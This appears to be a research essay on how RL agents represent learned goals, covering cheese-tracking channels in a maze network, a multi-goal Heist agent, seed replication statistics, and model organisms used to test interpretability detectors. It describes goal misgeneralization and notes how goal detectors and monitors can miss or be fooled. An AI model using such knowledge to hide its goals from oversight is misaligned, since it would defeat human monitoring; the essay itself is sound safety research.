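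The experiment also provides some evidence that channels can partly make up for the loss of others. The researchers first zeroed all 32 channels, then restored them one at a time. Zeroing a set of 13 was enough to repel the agent every time, so the other 19, with their normal activity, could not draw it into the arm. Restoring one more channel lowered the success rate by up to 25%. But the agent always had an intact arm available too, so the test can't show whether the 19 channels would guide it if nothing else attracted it.

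The researchers also tested whether the shared channels might be mixtures of separate signals, one for each object. They trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. If the network had separate signals, different features should have stood for different keys. But individual features still redirected the agent to several objects, depending on the value the researchers gave them. Most of the successful edits used values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity, so they are better evidence of what the later weights can do than of what the network does in ordinary play.

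Probes decoded the current target with 99.3% accuracy in the fourth convolutional layer and 76.8% in the second-to-last layer. Accuracy for the direction of movement rose from 63.6% to 67.3% between these layers. This order of processing is similar to that of the maze network, which marks the cheese's location halfway through and represents directions near the output.

### Why the number of goals may not explain the difference

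The Heist researchers suggest that a network with several goals may represent them quite differently from a network with one. In the maze network, eleven channels mark the cheese, while in the Heist network several targets share channels. But the two networks also differ in many other ways.

| | Maze network | Heist network |
|---|---|---|
| Targets in training | Cheese, always in the top-right region | Up to three keys and a gem, in a fixed order |
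| Convolutional layers | 15 | 5 |
| Channels in the layer edited | 128 | 32 |
| Training levels | 100,000 | Unlimited |
| Training steps | 200 million | About 800 million |
| Networks examined in detail | 1 | 1 |

Any of these differences might explain the result. A layer with 32 channels has less room than one with 128 to give each target its own channels. Depth may also matter. Hilton and colleagues (2020) studied a CoinRun network with five convolutional layers instead of twelve, and report that this concentrated the object-recognition features in a single layer. The last row of the table matters too, because a second Heist seed might have had separate channels for each key. Even within the one training run, individual channels changed in detail between checkpoints, and most of the published results come from a single checkpoint.

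The contrast may also be smaller than it looks. The maze contains only one kind of object, so we don't know whether the network's cheese channels would also mark a key. Near the maze network's output, one channel pushes the mouse upwards whether the cheese or the corner is in that direction, so this network also shares channels between targets. The Heist network has specialised channels in its first layer: five detect blue keys with over 90% accuracy, five detect red keys and three detect the gem. Since both networks have specialised and shared channels, a fair comparison would have to look at channels at matching depths.

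The cleanest way to isolate the effect of the number of goals would be to vary only the number of keys in the levels, using the same game and network and training several seeds for each number. To measure the effect of network depth, an experimenter could train the 15-layer network on Heist. The Heist researchers note that this larger network can learn the game from a limited set of levels, so the number of levels could also be held constant.

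Results from other games don't resolve the question. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a search for goal-directed reasoning in a small agent in an open-ended environment. The search found no redirectable reasoning of this kind, only reflexes tied to particular goals, which could be partly redirected. Bush and colleagues found that the network design that plans routes in Sokoban also seemed to plan connected paths step by step in Mini PacMan, but often towards a single object such as a pill.

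The CoinRun network also seems to hold the same information in several places, although the information is about an obstacle instead of a goal. Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights to remove a feature that detects buzzsaws, and the share of levels that the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. When they left the weights unchanged and made the buzzsaws invisible, the share rose to 32.20%. The edited network must therefore have had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

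### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues also proposed the *diversity hypothesis*, which says that a network usually learns interpretable features (ones that people can understand) if and only if the levels in its training environment vary enough. The variation has to be at the same level of abstraction as the features. For example, varying the positions of objects should help the network learn interpretable features that detect objects.

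The argument for "only if" is that a network trained on a few fixed levels can memorise them. It can rely on any detail that identifies the level, and such details mean little to a human observer. A network trained on thousands of layouts needs features that work in all of them, such as a detector for coins or enemies. The argument for "if" is weaker, because a network doesn't need to represent variation that is irrelevant to the task.

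CoinRun's generator randomises where objects are, but the objects have only a handful of appearances and follow a few simple rules. Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features mainly in the layer that locates objects. Earlier layers seemed to hold memorised colour patterns, and later ones combined objects in ways the researchers couldn't interpret. When they trained a network on only 100 levels, its features focused on irrelevant background objects. Its estimate of success also rose smoothly during a level, as if it had memorised the number of steps to the end.

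To measure the effect, they varied the number of training levels, using seven different values and training two networks at each. Two researchers separately rated eight features of each network without being told how many levels it was trained on. The averages below come from the published scores.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
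|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

The trend holds despite noisy ratings. Every rating for networks trained on 10,000 levels or more is higher than every rating for networks trained on 3,000 or fewer. But the raters could disagree widely about a single network. For one network trained on 100 levels, one rater judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could partly guess the number of levels from the graphs they were shown, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

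Interpretability also doesn't always rise with generalization. Networks trained on 1,000 levels completed 11 percentage points more of the unseen levels than networks trained on 100, but their features were no easier to interpret. This may be noise, or a network may need to generalize quite well before people can interpret its features.

No later study appears to have repeated these ratings with more seeds or in another game. However, *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) tests the link between diversity and generalization, on which the explanation depends, using agents trained on between 1 and 10,000 levels of several games. More levels improved generalization in every game, but the size of the effect varied widely. The published test statistics imply that the number of levels accounts for about 97% of the variance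 in generalization in a traffic game and 90% in a cooking game, but only 30% in a game about harvesting apples.

In some settings, training on many levels may not be necessary. *Witness* (2026) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning on fixed levels of puzzle games also improved on new boards with the same rules. The paper concludes that training should vary the rules rather than the levels. Unlike a network with random initial weights, however, its model could already complete some levels before this training. The paper also doesn't measure whether the model's features are interpretable.

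The maze network and the Heist network both trained on at least 100,000 levels, so the hypothesis predicts interpretable features in both. It doesn't directly predict whether targets will share channels, but its qualification about levels of abstraction suggests why they might in Heist. Heist varies where the keys are but never the order in which the agent needs them. The remaining keys determine the current target, so the network may have little need for a separate signal for each target. Training agents on a version of Heist that varies this order would test the explanation.

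### Mazes, checkpoints and seeds

Testing a network in more mazes measures that network more precisely, but it does not add seeds. For a claim about what training produces, the unit of replication is the trained network. *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) follows this principle. When it relates an agent's search strategy to how strongly the agent's units respond to location, it treats each agent as a single data point, however many units the agent has.

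Suppose an experimenter inserts a false target into a network and records how often the agent goes there. Let the true success rates of networks from different seeds have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and let results from one test maze to the next have a standard deviation of 40 points, which is about right if the edit works 80% of the time. With S networks, each tested in its own M mazes, the average success rate has a standard error of

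√(10²/S + 40²/(S·M))

One network tested in 100 mazes gives 10.8 points. Testing it in 10,000 mazes lowers this only to 10.0, because the first term doesn't change. Testing ten networks in 100 mazes each gives 3.4 points with a tenth as many tests.

Someone who tests one network in 10,000 mazes and ignores the first term would report a standard error of 0.4 points. That standard error is correct for this particular network, but too small by a factor of 25 for networks trained this way in general.

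Other repetitions can also be mistaken for additional seeds. The Heist run produced 60 checkpoints, but they share a training history, so agreement among them can't show what another run would have learned. The Heist researchers also trained five sparse autoencoders per layer. Comparing these tests whether the measuring tool gives stable results on one network.

A set of networks can also count as replications for one claim but not for another. The 140 Minecraft agents, for example, are replications for a claim about fine-tuning, but only a single case for a claim about training from scratch.

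### How many seeds are enough?

Suppose a researcher examines n randomly chosen seeds and finds the same pattern in all of them. If a proportion p of all training runs has the pattern, the probability of this result is pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

If all five of five seeds have the pattern, the lower bound on the share of runs that have it is 0.55, so almost half of all runs could still lack it. If only four of the five seeds have it, the bound falls to 0.34.

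If an alternative solution occurs in a proportion q of runs, the probability that none of n seeds produces it is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a solution that occurs in 20% of runs, that probability with five seeds is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

| Seeds, all with the same pattern | Lower bound on the pattern's frequency | Chance of missing a solution found in 20% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
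| 10 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| 14 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.000002 |

The first row applies to the eleven cheese channels. Even a bound of 0.05 is too generous here, because the formula assumes that researchers choose networks at random and decide in advance what to look for, and Mini and colleagues did neither.

The same caution applies to the Sokoban networks. All five have kernels that extend a route forwards and backwards, which gives a lower bound of 0.55. But the researchers formed their hypothesis on the first network, so only the other four count as tests of it, and the bound drops to 0.47. The real frequency could quite plausibly be near 100%, but four networks are too few to establish that.

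Finding very rare solutions takes far more runs. Among the 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. If such agents occur once in 512 runs, an experimenter needs about 1,533 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. A group of 512 runs would contain none 37% of the time. The true frequency is also very uncertain, because one case in 512 is compatible with anything from about one in 20,000 to one in 90.

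Training 1,533 agents on one graphics processor would take about six weeks in the simplified maze, at 40 minutes per agent, and seven years in the original version, at 40 hours per agent. Searching for rare solutions is therefore practical mainly in small environments, where it is least clear that the results apply to larger networks.

Counting successes also discards information. If the researcher records a success rate for each network instead of a yes or no, a few seeds can give a useful estimate of the average, but still a poor estimate of how much networks vary. With five seeds and normally distributed results, the true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one. With thirty seeds, the range is 0.8 to 1.3.

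### Several seeds in each of several environments

More seeds can't show whether a finding holds in other games. To study both kinds of variation, an experimenter needs E environments with S networks in each. Suppose each network faces M test levels. The result for network s in environment e on test level m is

y = μ + aₑ + bₑₛ + εₑₛₘ

Here μ is the average over all environments, aₑ is how far environment e departs from that average, bₑₛ is how far a network departs from the average for its environment, and εₑₛₘ is the remaining variation between test levels. The variances of these three departures, σ²_env, σ²_seed and σ²_level, are called variance components. An analysis of variance estimates them from three *mean squares*, which measure the spread between environments, between networks in the same environment, and between test levels for the same network.

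| Source of variation | Degrees of freedom | Expected mean square |
|---|---|---|
| Between environments | E − 1 | σ²_level + M·σ²_seed + S·M·σ²_env |
| Between seeds in the same environment | E(S − 1) | σ²_level + M·σ²_seed |
| Between test levels for the same network | E·S(M − 1) | σ²_level |

The degrees of freedom are the number of independent comparisons available. Subtracting the second mean square from the first and dividing by S·M gives an estimate of σ²_env. With one environment, the first mean square has E − 1 = 0 degrees of freedom, so neither it nor σ²_env can be estimated, however many seeds the experimenter trains. For example, the five Sokoban networks provide information about variation between seeds but not between games.

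The comparison between the maze and Heist has the opposite problem. It has two environments but only one network in each, so it can't measure how much networks vary between seeds. The networks also differ in architecture and amount of training, so any difference between them could come from the game, the seed, the architecture, the training, or some combination of these.

The standard error of the overall average shows what this means for a general claim:

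√(σ²_env/E + σ²_seed/(E·S) + σ²_level/(E·S·M))

Suppose the standard deviations are 15 points between environments, 10 between seeds and 40 between test levels, with 100 test levels per network. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured them for goal representations. An experimenter who can train twenty networks could divide them as follows.

| Environments | Seeds in each | Standard error for environments in general | What the design can estimate |
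|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15.2 points | Variation between seeds only |
| 4 | 5 | 7.9 points | Both kinds of variation |
| 10 | 2 | 5.3 points | Both kinds of variation |
| 20 | 1 | 4.1 points | Only the two combined |

The first design is misleading because the standard error estimated from its data would be only 2.4 points. That estimate leaves out the 15 points that come from the environment, which can't be detected from the data. The last design gives the most precise average but can't show whether the differences come from games or seeds. Either of the middle designs would be better for testing whether seeds agree, though four environments provide only three degrees of freedom for σ²_env, so that estimate would be rough.

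Too few seeds in each environment can also make environments appear to differ when they don't. *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods* (2023) ranks pre-trained vision networks by how well robots learn to act with them. In reinforcement learning, the rankings in two simulated environments were entirely different. But the confidence intervals of most networks overlapped so much that the ranking within each environment was unreliable, so the difference is weak evidence that the best network depends on the environment.

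For behaviour, Langosco and colleagues came close to the full design by training agents from several seeds in each of their main experiments. In one of these, Keys and Chests (adapted from Heist), the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The unintended target was a means to the reward in this game, a direction in CoinRun, and a corner in the maze. Each kind of misgeneralization was consistent across seeds, so the environment seems to have affected the target more than the seed did. But Langosco and colleagues built each game so that agents would be likely to learn one particular substitute for the intended goal, so the differences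 between their games can't serve as an estimate of σ²_env for games in general.

A similar experiment on internal representations could start from existing networks. Hilton and colleagues have published the weights of networks trained on all 16 games in the collection that includes CoinRun, the maze and Heist. An experimenter could choose several games with a visible target and train networks from more seeds on each, with the same architecture, number of levels and number of steps.

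The outcome would have to mean the same thing in every game. A count such as "eleven channels" would not work, because it depends on the layer's width and on a judgement by eye. A better measure would be how often an agent goes to a false target when the experimenter resamples one, two, four or eight channels in a layer, chosen by the same rule in every network. If that rule uses the results of the intervention, the success rate should be measured on new levels. If the games were chosen because they have a clear target, the estimate would apply to games of that kind, and not to environments such as Minecraft, where the agent's goal is often unclear.

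## What can be inferred about a learned objective from where and how it is represented?

Even if every seed produced the same cheese-tracking channels, we still wouldn't know what their activity represents. In the comments on the first post about the maze network, CatGoddess asked why the researchers treated channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. The channel could instead encode a belief about where the cheese is, since the belief is what should change when someone moves the cheese.

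Successful steering does not answer this objection, because changing a belief can change behavior without changing the goal. A person who wrongly believes that a shop is on the left will turn left, although what they want to buy is the same.

### Belief or motive

One of the researchers replied that changing where the mouse "thinks" the cheese is located counts as changing its motivation. By motivation, the researcher meant the part of the computation that draws the mouse towards a target, which normally tracks the cheese. Any motivation must consist of simpler operations that don't look like motivation on their own, so it is no surprise that one step holds only a location. In the post itself, Mini and colleagues similarly call the channels "inputs to goal-oriented circuits" and suggest that they pass on the cheese's position.

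This is a reasonable definition of motivation, but it weakens the claim of redundancy. If the eleven channels are inputs, the network may only be storing the cheese's location several times, and a single circuit could still turn that location into attraction.

CatGoddess also doubted that editing beliefs would control a more capable agent. When given a false cheese position, the mouse walks there, but an agent with complicated plans might respond to a false belief in many ways. The researcher agreed and said the aim was mainly to understand how training builds motivations.

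An experiment on a policy that tracks something it avoids could separate belief from motive. In *Understanding RL vision*, Hilton and colleagues removed a buzzsaw detector from a CoinRun network, where buzzsaws are obstacles the agent avoids. If an experimenter instead activated the detector where there was no buzzsaw and the agent jumped, the edit would have steered the agent without making anything attractive to it.

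A stronger test would use one network that sometimes approaches an object and sometimes avoids it. For example, cheese could earn a reward in mazes with grey walls, while in mazes with blue walls it earns a penalty and the reward is in the corner. The mazes would need loops so that the mouse could get around cheese on its route. The two kinds of component should then respond differently to edits.

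| Edit | Grey walls, cheese rewarded | Blue walls, cheese penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Mark a false square in a location channel | Mouse goes to the false square | Mouse avoids the false square |
| Give a motive component its activity from a maze with the other wall colour | Mouse avoids the real cheese | Mouse goes to the real cheese |

A component that passed the second test might encode only the colour of the walls, which is again a belief. To check, the experimenter could vary the signal for the penalty, for example using wall colour in some mazes and the mouse's colour in others, and look for activity that follows the penalty whichever signal is used.

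In the original mazes, the cheese was always worth reaching, so the network didn't need activity that represents wanting it. The attraction could be built into the weights that process the cheese's location. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports results consistent with this from a 5-million-parameter transformer that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Attempts to redirect the agent through representations found with probes had little success, but fine-tuning that changed only a few weights located small groups of weights that determine which rewards the agent pursues. This evidence is only suggestive, because fine-tuning can also create a preference that wasn't there before.

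In *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, adding the same number to every activation in a channel could redirect the Heist agent to a different target. Because a uniform change does not mark any particular place, this looks more like changing a motive than changing a belief about where the target is. But the edit could also have changed the network's information about which keys it had already collected, and that would be a belief too.

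Some learned objectives may not involve an object. Koch, Langosco and colleagues describe CoinRun agents that follow a rule about their own actions, "move right", instead of pursuing the reward. No simple feature of the picture, such as the yellow coin, would reveal this rule. A search for channels that track objects could therefore find a good coin detector and miss the rule the agent follows.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on the Sokoban networks, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that he hoped to understand such mechanisms in small models first. Researchers could then check whether large language models have "want machinery" and act on it. Finding where a model stores facts about a target would be only a first step toward that.

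### Several goals or several copies?

Mini and colleagues see the maze network as a collection of goals that become active in different contexts. This fits shard theory, a proposal that reinforcement learning builds many separate influences on behaviour, called shards, each stronger in some situations than in others. On this reading, the cheese-tracking channels are redundant because they feed several cheese-seeking computations, each active under different conditions.

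The mouse's behaviour does not favour shard theory as clearly as the theory's supporters suggest. They argue that if training had selected a single goal that maximises reward, the mouse should always seek the cheese, because the cheese could be on any free square in the top-right region and going there did not guarantee a reward. But heading for the top right and turning towards the cheese only when close to it also earned high reward in training, and this behaviour can be described as two goals or as one rule with a condition.

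On the other reading, the eleven channels are copies of one input feature, and later layers use them in simple navigation rules. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, the study of the network's last convolutional layer, supports this reading. It tentatively labels ten influential channels, seven as favouring mainly one direction, such as "up", and three as favouring either of two directions. The post proposes that the final layers add up the channels' support for each direction and that the mouse moves in the direction with the highest total. No component would then have to represent the aim of getting cheese.

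The rules may also depend partly on how the mazes are generated. If the squares are numbered from zero, those with two even coordinates are always open and those with two odd coordinates are always walls. At many squares, the mouse can therefore move only up and down or only left and right. The post raises the question of whether channels that mean "go up" would exist in less regular mazes. Only two of the ten labels were checked on random mazes, so the general picture remains a hypothesis.

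The channels' pushes could add up under either reading, because shards could also compete by adding their pushes together. The readings differ on whether different channels matter in different mazes. Suppose the intact mouse finds the cheese in 1,100 test mazes. If each of the eleven channels controls the outcome in its own 100 mazes, zeroing five channels makes the mouse miss the cheese in 500 of them.

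Suppose the 11 channels are copies of one another, later layers average them, and the mouse seeks the cheese whenever the average is above 40% of its normal value. Zeroing six channels leaves 5/11 of the signal, or 45%, so the mouse still seeks the cheese. Zeroing a seventh channel leaves 36%, and the mouse stops seeking the cheese in all 1,100 mazes.

Real mazes would probably have different thresholds, so copies could also produce a gradual decline. A more informative test would compare which mazes the mouse fails in after losing different channels.

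| Test | Several context-dependent goals | Copies of one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Zero one channel | Failures in particular kinds of maze | Little change, or a slight weakening in most mazes |
| Zero one set of five channels, then a different five | Failures in different mazes | Failures in mostly the same mazes |
| Examine new seeds | Differences in the cheese-seeking circuits predict differences in behaviour | The number of copies can vary without changing behaviour |

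Zeroing all eleven channels together would not help, since both readings predict less cheese-seeking and an intact tendency to go to the corner.

The existing evidence is mixed. Edits to channel 42 worked only in certain parts of the maze, which suggests that different channels represent the goal in different contexts. But zeroing channel 55 slightly weakened cheese-seeking across dozens of mazes, as we would expect if the channel held one of many copies of the goal. The network may also do both, with several copies for each of a few contexts.

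### Several valid explanations of one network

More than one explanation may also fit the results of experiments on a single network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether only one explanation of a network can pass the usual tests. They call this property *identifiability*, a term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely.

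They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it from simpler logical operations:

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

The network is small enough for a computer to test every subnetwork. Méloux and colleagues ran each one with all other units and connections removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for every way to assign each unit a logical operation that matched its activity. The 85 circuits had an average of about 536 valid assignments each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

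They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of units that could hold the intermediate results. They tested each group by resampling its activity and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of competing explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. Choosing the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate.

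The assignments are a more serious problem than the 85 circuits. Each circuit is a sufficient set, and a redundant network can contain many of those, but the assignments attribute different operations to the same units. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few ways to test an explanation, although the experimenters added noise to the inputs. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to large language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

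Several explanations can fit the same network's weights, and training more networks does not remove this problem. It is separate from variation between seeds, which could occur even if each network had exactly one valid explanation. Researchers can easily confuse the two when they describe two networks with different algorithms, because each description might fit both networks. A fair comparison would test both descriptions on both networks.

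The dispute over channel 55 is similar. As long as cheese is always worth reaching, editing the channel can have the same effect on the mouse whether the edit moves the believed location of the cheese or the target of a motive. Testing the edit in mazes where the cheese carries a penalty would distinguish these explanations, but repeating it in thousands of ordinary mazes would not.

Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic position that an explanation only needs to predict behaviour or help people control it, so several explanations can be equally acceptable. For learned goals, this works as long as the explanations predict the same behaviour in the situations the agent will meet. Goal misgeneralization is a problem because an agent can meet situations where the predictions differ.

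### Editing and monitoring

When a network represents a goal in several places, removing the goal is harder than adding a competing target. A strong edit to channel 55 often redirected the mouse, but zeroing the channel had only a slight effect. An engineer who wants an agent to stop pursuing something therefore has to find enough of the copies, including any in parts of the network nobody has examined. Even if the agent stops pursuing it in familiar mazes, the remaining copies might matter more in unfamiliar ones.

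A detector that uses the activity of particular channels will not normally work on a network trained from a new seed, so its designers have to refit it. They also have to repeat the causal tests, because the refitted detector might locate the cheese perfectly even in a network that always goes to the corner.

A network's algorithm can stay the same after retraining even if its location in the network changes. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite Tigges and colleagues, who followed language-model circuits across checkpoints and model sizes and found that the high-level mechanisms were consistent but the neurons involved changed considerably. They also cite Rivière and Trott, who found that the layers containing the most important attention heads for distinguishing word senses varied between seeds. Biderman and colleagues conclude that a claim such as "neuron 347 in layer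 8 detects indirect objects" is at the wrong level of description for a scientific theory.

However, Biderman and colleagues also cite cases where the high-level mechanisms differ between runs and lead to different behaviour in unusual situations. So the claim that every Sokoban seed extends routes square by square still needs to be checked in a new seed, although it is more likely to hold there than a list of channel numbers.

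Redundancy can be useful for a monitor that reads a network without changing it. Suppose three channels each give the wrong location for the cheese 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. A monitor that uses the majority answer will be wrong at most 2.8% of the time. If someone tampers with one channel, comparing it with the other two can also reveal the change.

The channels' errors are probably not fully independent, because they all depend on the same image. An object that looks like cheese could cause errors in all of them. If the channels serve different contexts, they may also differ even when nothing is wrong. And finding more channels that encode a location doesn't show why the network would go there.

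### How training affects what researchers can find

Researchers often test such detectors on *model organisms*, models they have trained to show a particular behaviour. Because they know the behaviour, they can check whether a detector finds it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested whether the result depends on how the behaviour was trained.

The researchers made 61 versions of two small language models, each with one of three harmless quirks. Some models believed false facts about baking cakes, some favoured Italian food when discussing food, and some mentioned submarines when discussing military matters. The seven training methods included further training on examples of the behaviour, on documents that described it, and on pairs of better and worse answers. In the most realistic method, the researchers inserted the quirk into an ordinary stage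 of the model's original training.

A stronger quirk might be easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted the training until models trained to have the same quirk showed it about equally often. Nearly all were within six percentage points of the model trained by the realistic method. They then applied four interpretability methods. One was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

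The interpretability methods' success varied widely between models that behaved alike. The realistic version was among the hardest to interpret with the oracle and with activation steering. The ranking of the other training methods often changed with the quirk, the interpretability method or the underlying model. Models trained to mention submarines were also generally harder to interpret when their training examples were synthetic.

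The clearest difference came from *distillation*, in which a new model learns from the answers of one that already has the quirk. The researchers trained 96 such students, using a different underlying model from the teacher's. The oracle identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in students and 41.1% of the time in directly trained models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of the usual training examples leaves traces that are easy to find. The students learned from ordinary-looking answers and would not have picked up those traces.

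The random order of the training data mattered much less. The researchers trained the cake-baking models with three different orders, and the interpretability methods' scores were usually close. This is only weak evidence that seeds don't matter in general, because all the methods did fairly badly on the cake-baking quirk, and low scores have little room to differ. The three runs also started from the same trained model, so they resemble the fine-tuned Minecraft agents more than networks trained from different initial weights.

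None of these quirks is a goal in the sense that reaching the cheese is, although the preference for Italian food comes close. The models are also small, with about a billion weights. Still, the experiment shows that two models can behave the same way without being equally easy to interpret. A method that finds a goal added by brief further training might miss one that developed gradually. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models that were made in many different ways but show the behaviour equally strongly.

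### Studying the training run

Biderman and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers should study how training produces a model's behaviour, instead of examining only the finished model. They describe three increasingly difficult abilities that would indicate progress: predicting a property before training ends, changing the course of a run that is going wrong, and designing training that reliably produces a desired property.

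Researchers who average results over seeds treat the differences between seeds as noise. This makes sense if they want to know what training usually produces. If they want to know why one maze network seeks cheese and another ignores it, they need to explain those differences.

Earlier work found that induction heads, attention heads that help a language model continue a repeated pattern, form abruptly during training, at the same time as the model gets better at using information in its prompt. Such timing can suggest a causal link, which researchers can test by changing when a structure develops. Chen and colleagues manipulated when a model's internal representation of sentence structure appeared, and confirmed that it led to a later jump in grammatical ability.

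The same approach would suit the maze network. *Localizing goal misgeneralization* offers the "wild guess" that the mouse first learned to go to the top-right corner and only later to the cheese, and that training ended before the old tendency disappeared. If so, the mouse should go to the corner more consistently at early checkpoints, and the cheese channels should start to influence its behaviour later in training. Researchers could check this order in several seeds. They could also train networks with the cheese placed anywhere at first and restrict it to the top-right region later. If the preference for the corner depends on what the mouse learns first, this change should weaken it.

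Studying many runs takes much more computing than studying one finished network, and people who have to deploy a model may not be able to wait for a general theory. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term safeguards are often necessary, but argue that research on training should supplement them because repairs to finished models often fail in new conditions.

### The case for studying the deployed network

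A developer could object that users interact with one particular network. If that network pursues the wrong goal, it doesn't help users that most other seeds would have produced a network that pursues the right one. A detector that works only on the deployed network may be all the developer needs, in which case results from studying that network don't have to generalize to other seeds.

This argument is sound for many practical purposes. If the maze network were in use, we would learn more about its safety by testing an edit on it in 10,000 mazes than by testing ten networks trained from other seeds in 1,000 mazes each. Biderman and colleagues also grant that explaining why a model gave a certain answer can be useful for product assurance and legal compliance.

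But developers can rarely test every situation a model will meet, so they have to rely partly on what they know about similar models. Their tools were also developed on other networks, and the results of Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a tool's success on a test model can be a poor predictor of its success on the deployed one. A detector that finds nothing may have missed a goal represented in an unfamiliar way.

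The deployed network's weights also change with each update, and a model retrained from scratch is in effect a new seed, often with a new training method. An explanation of the old network can suggest where to look in the new one, but the developer would have to repeat the edits and behavioural tests before relying on that explanation.
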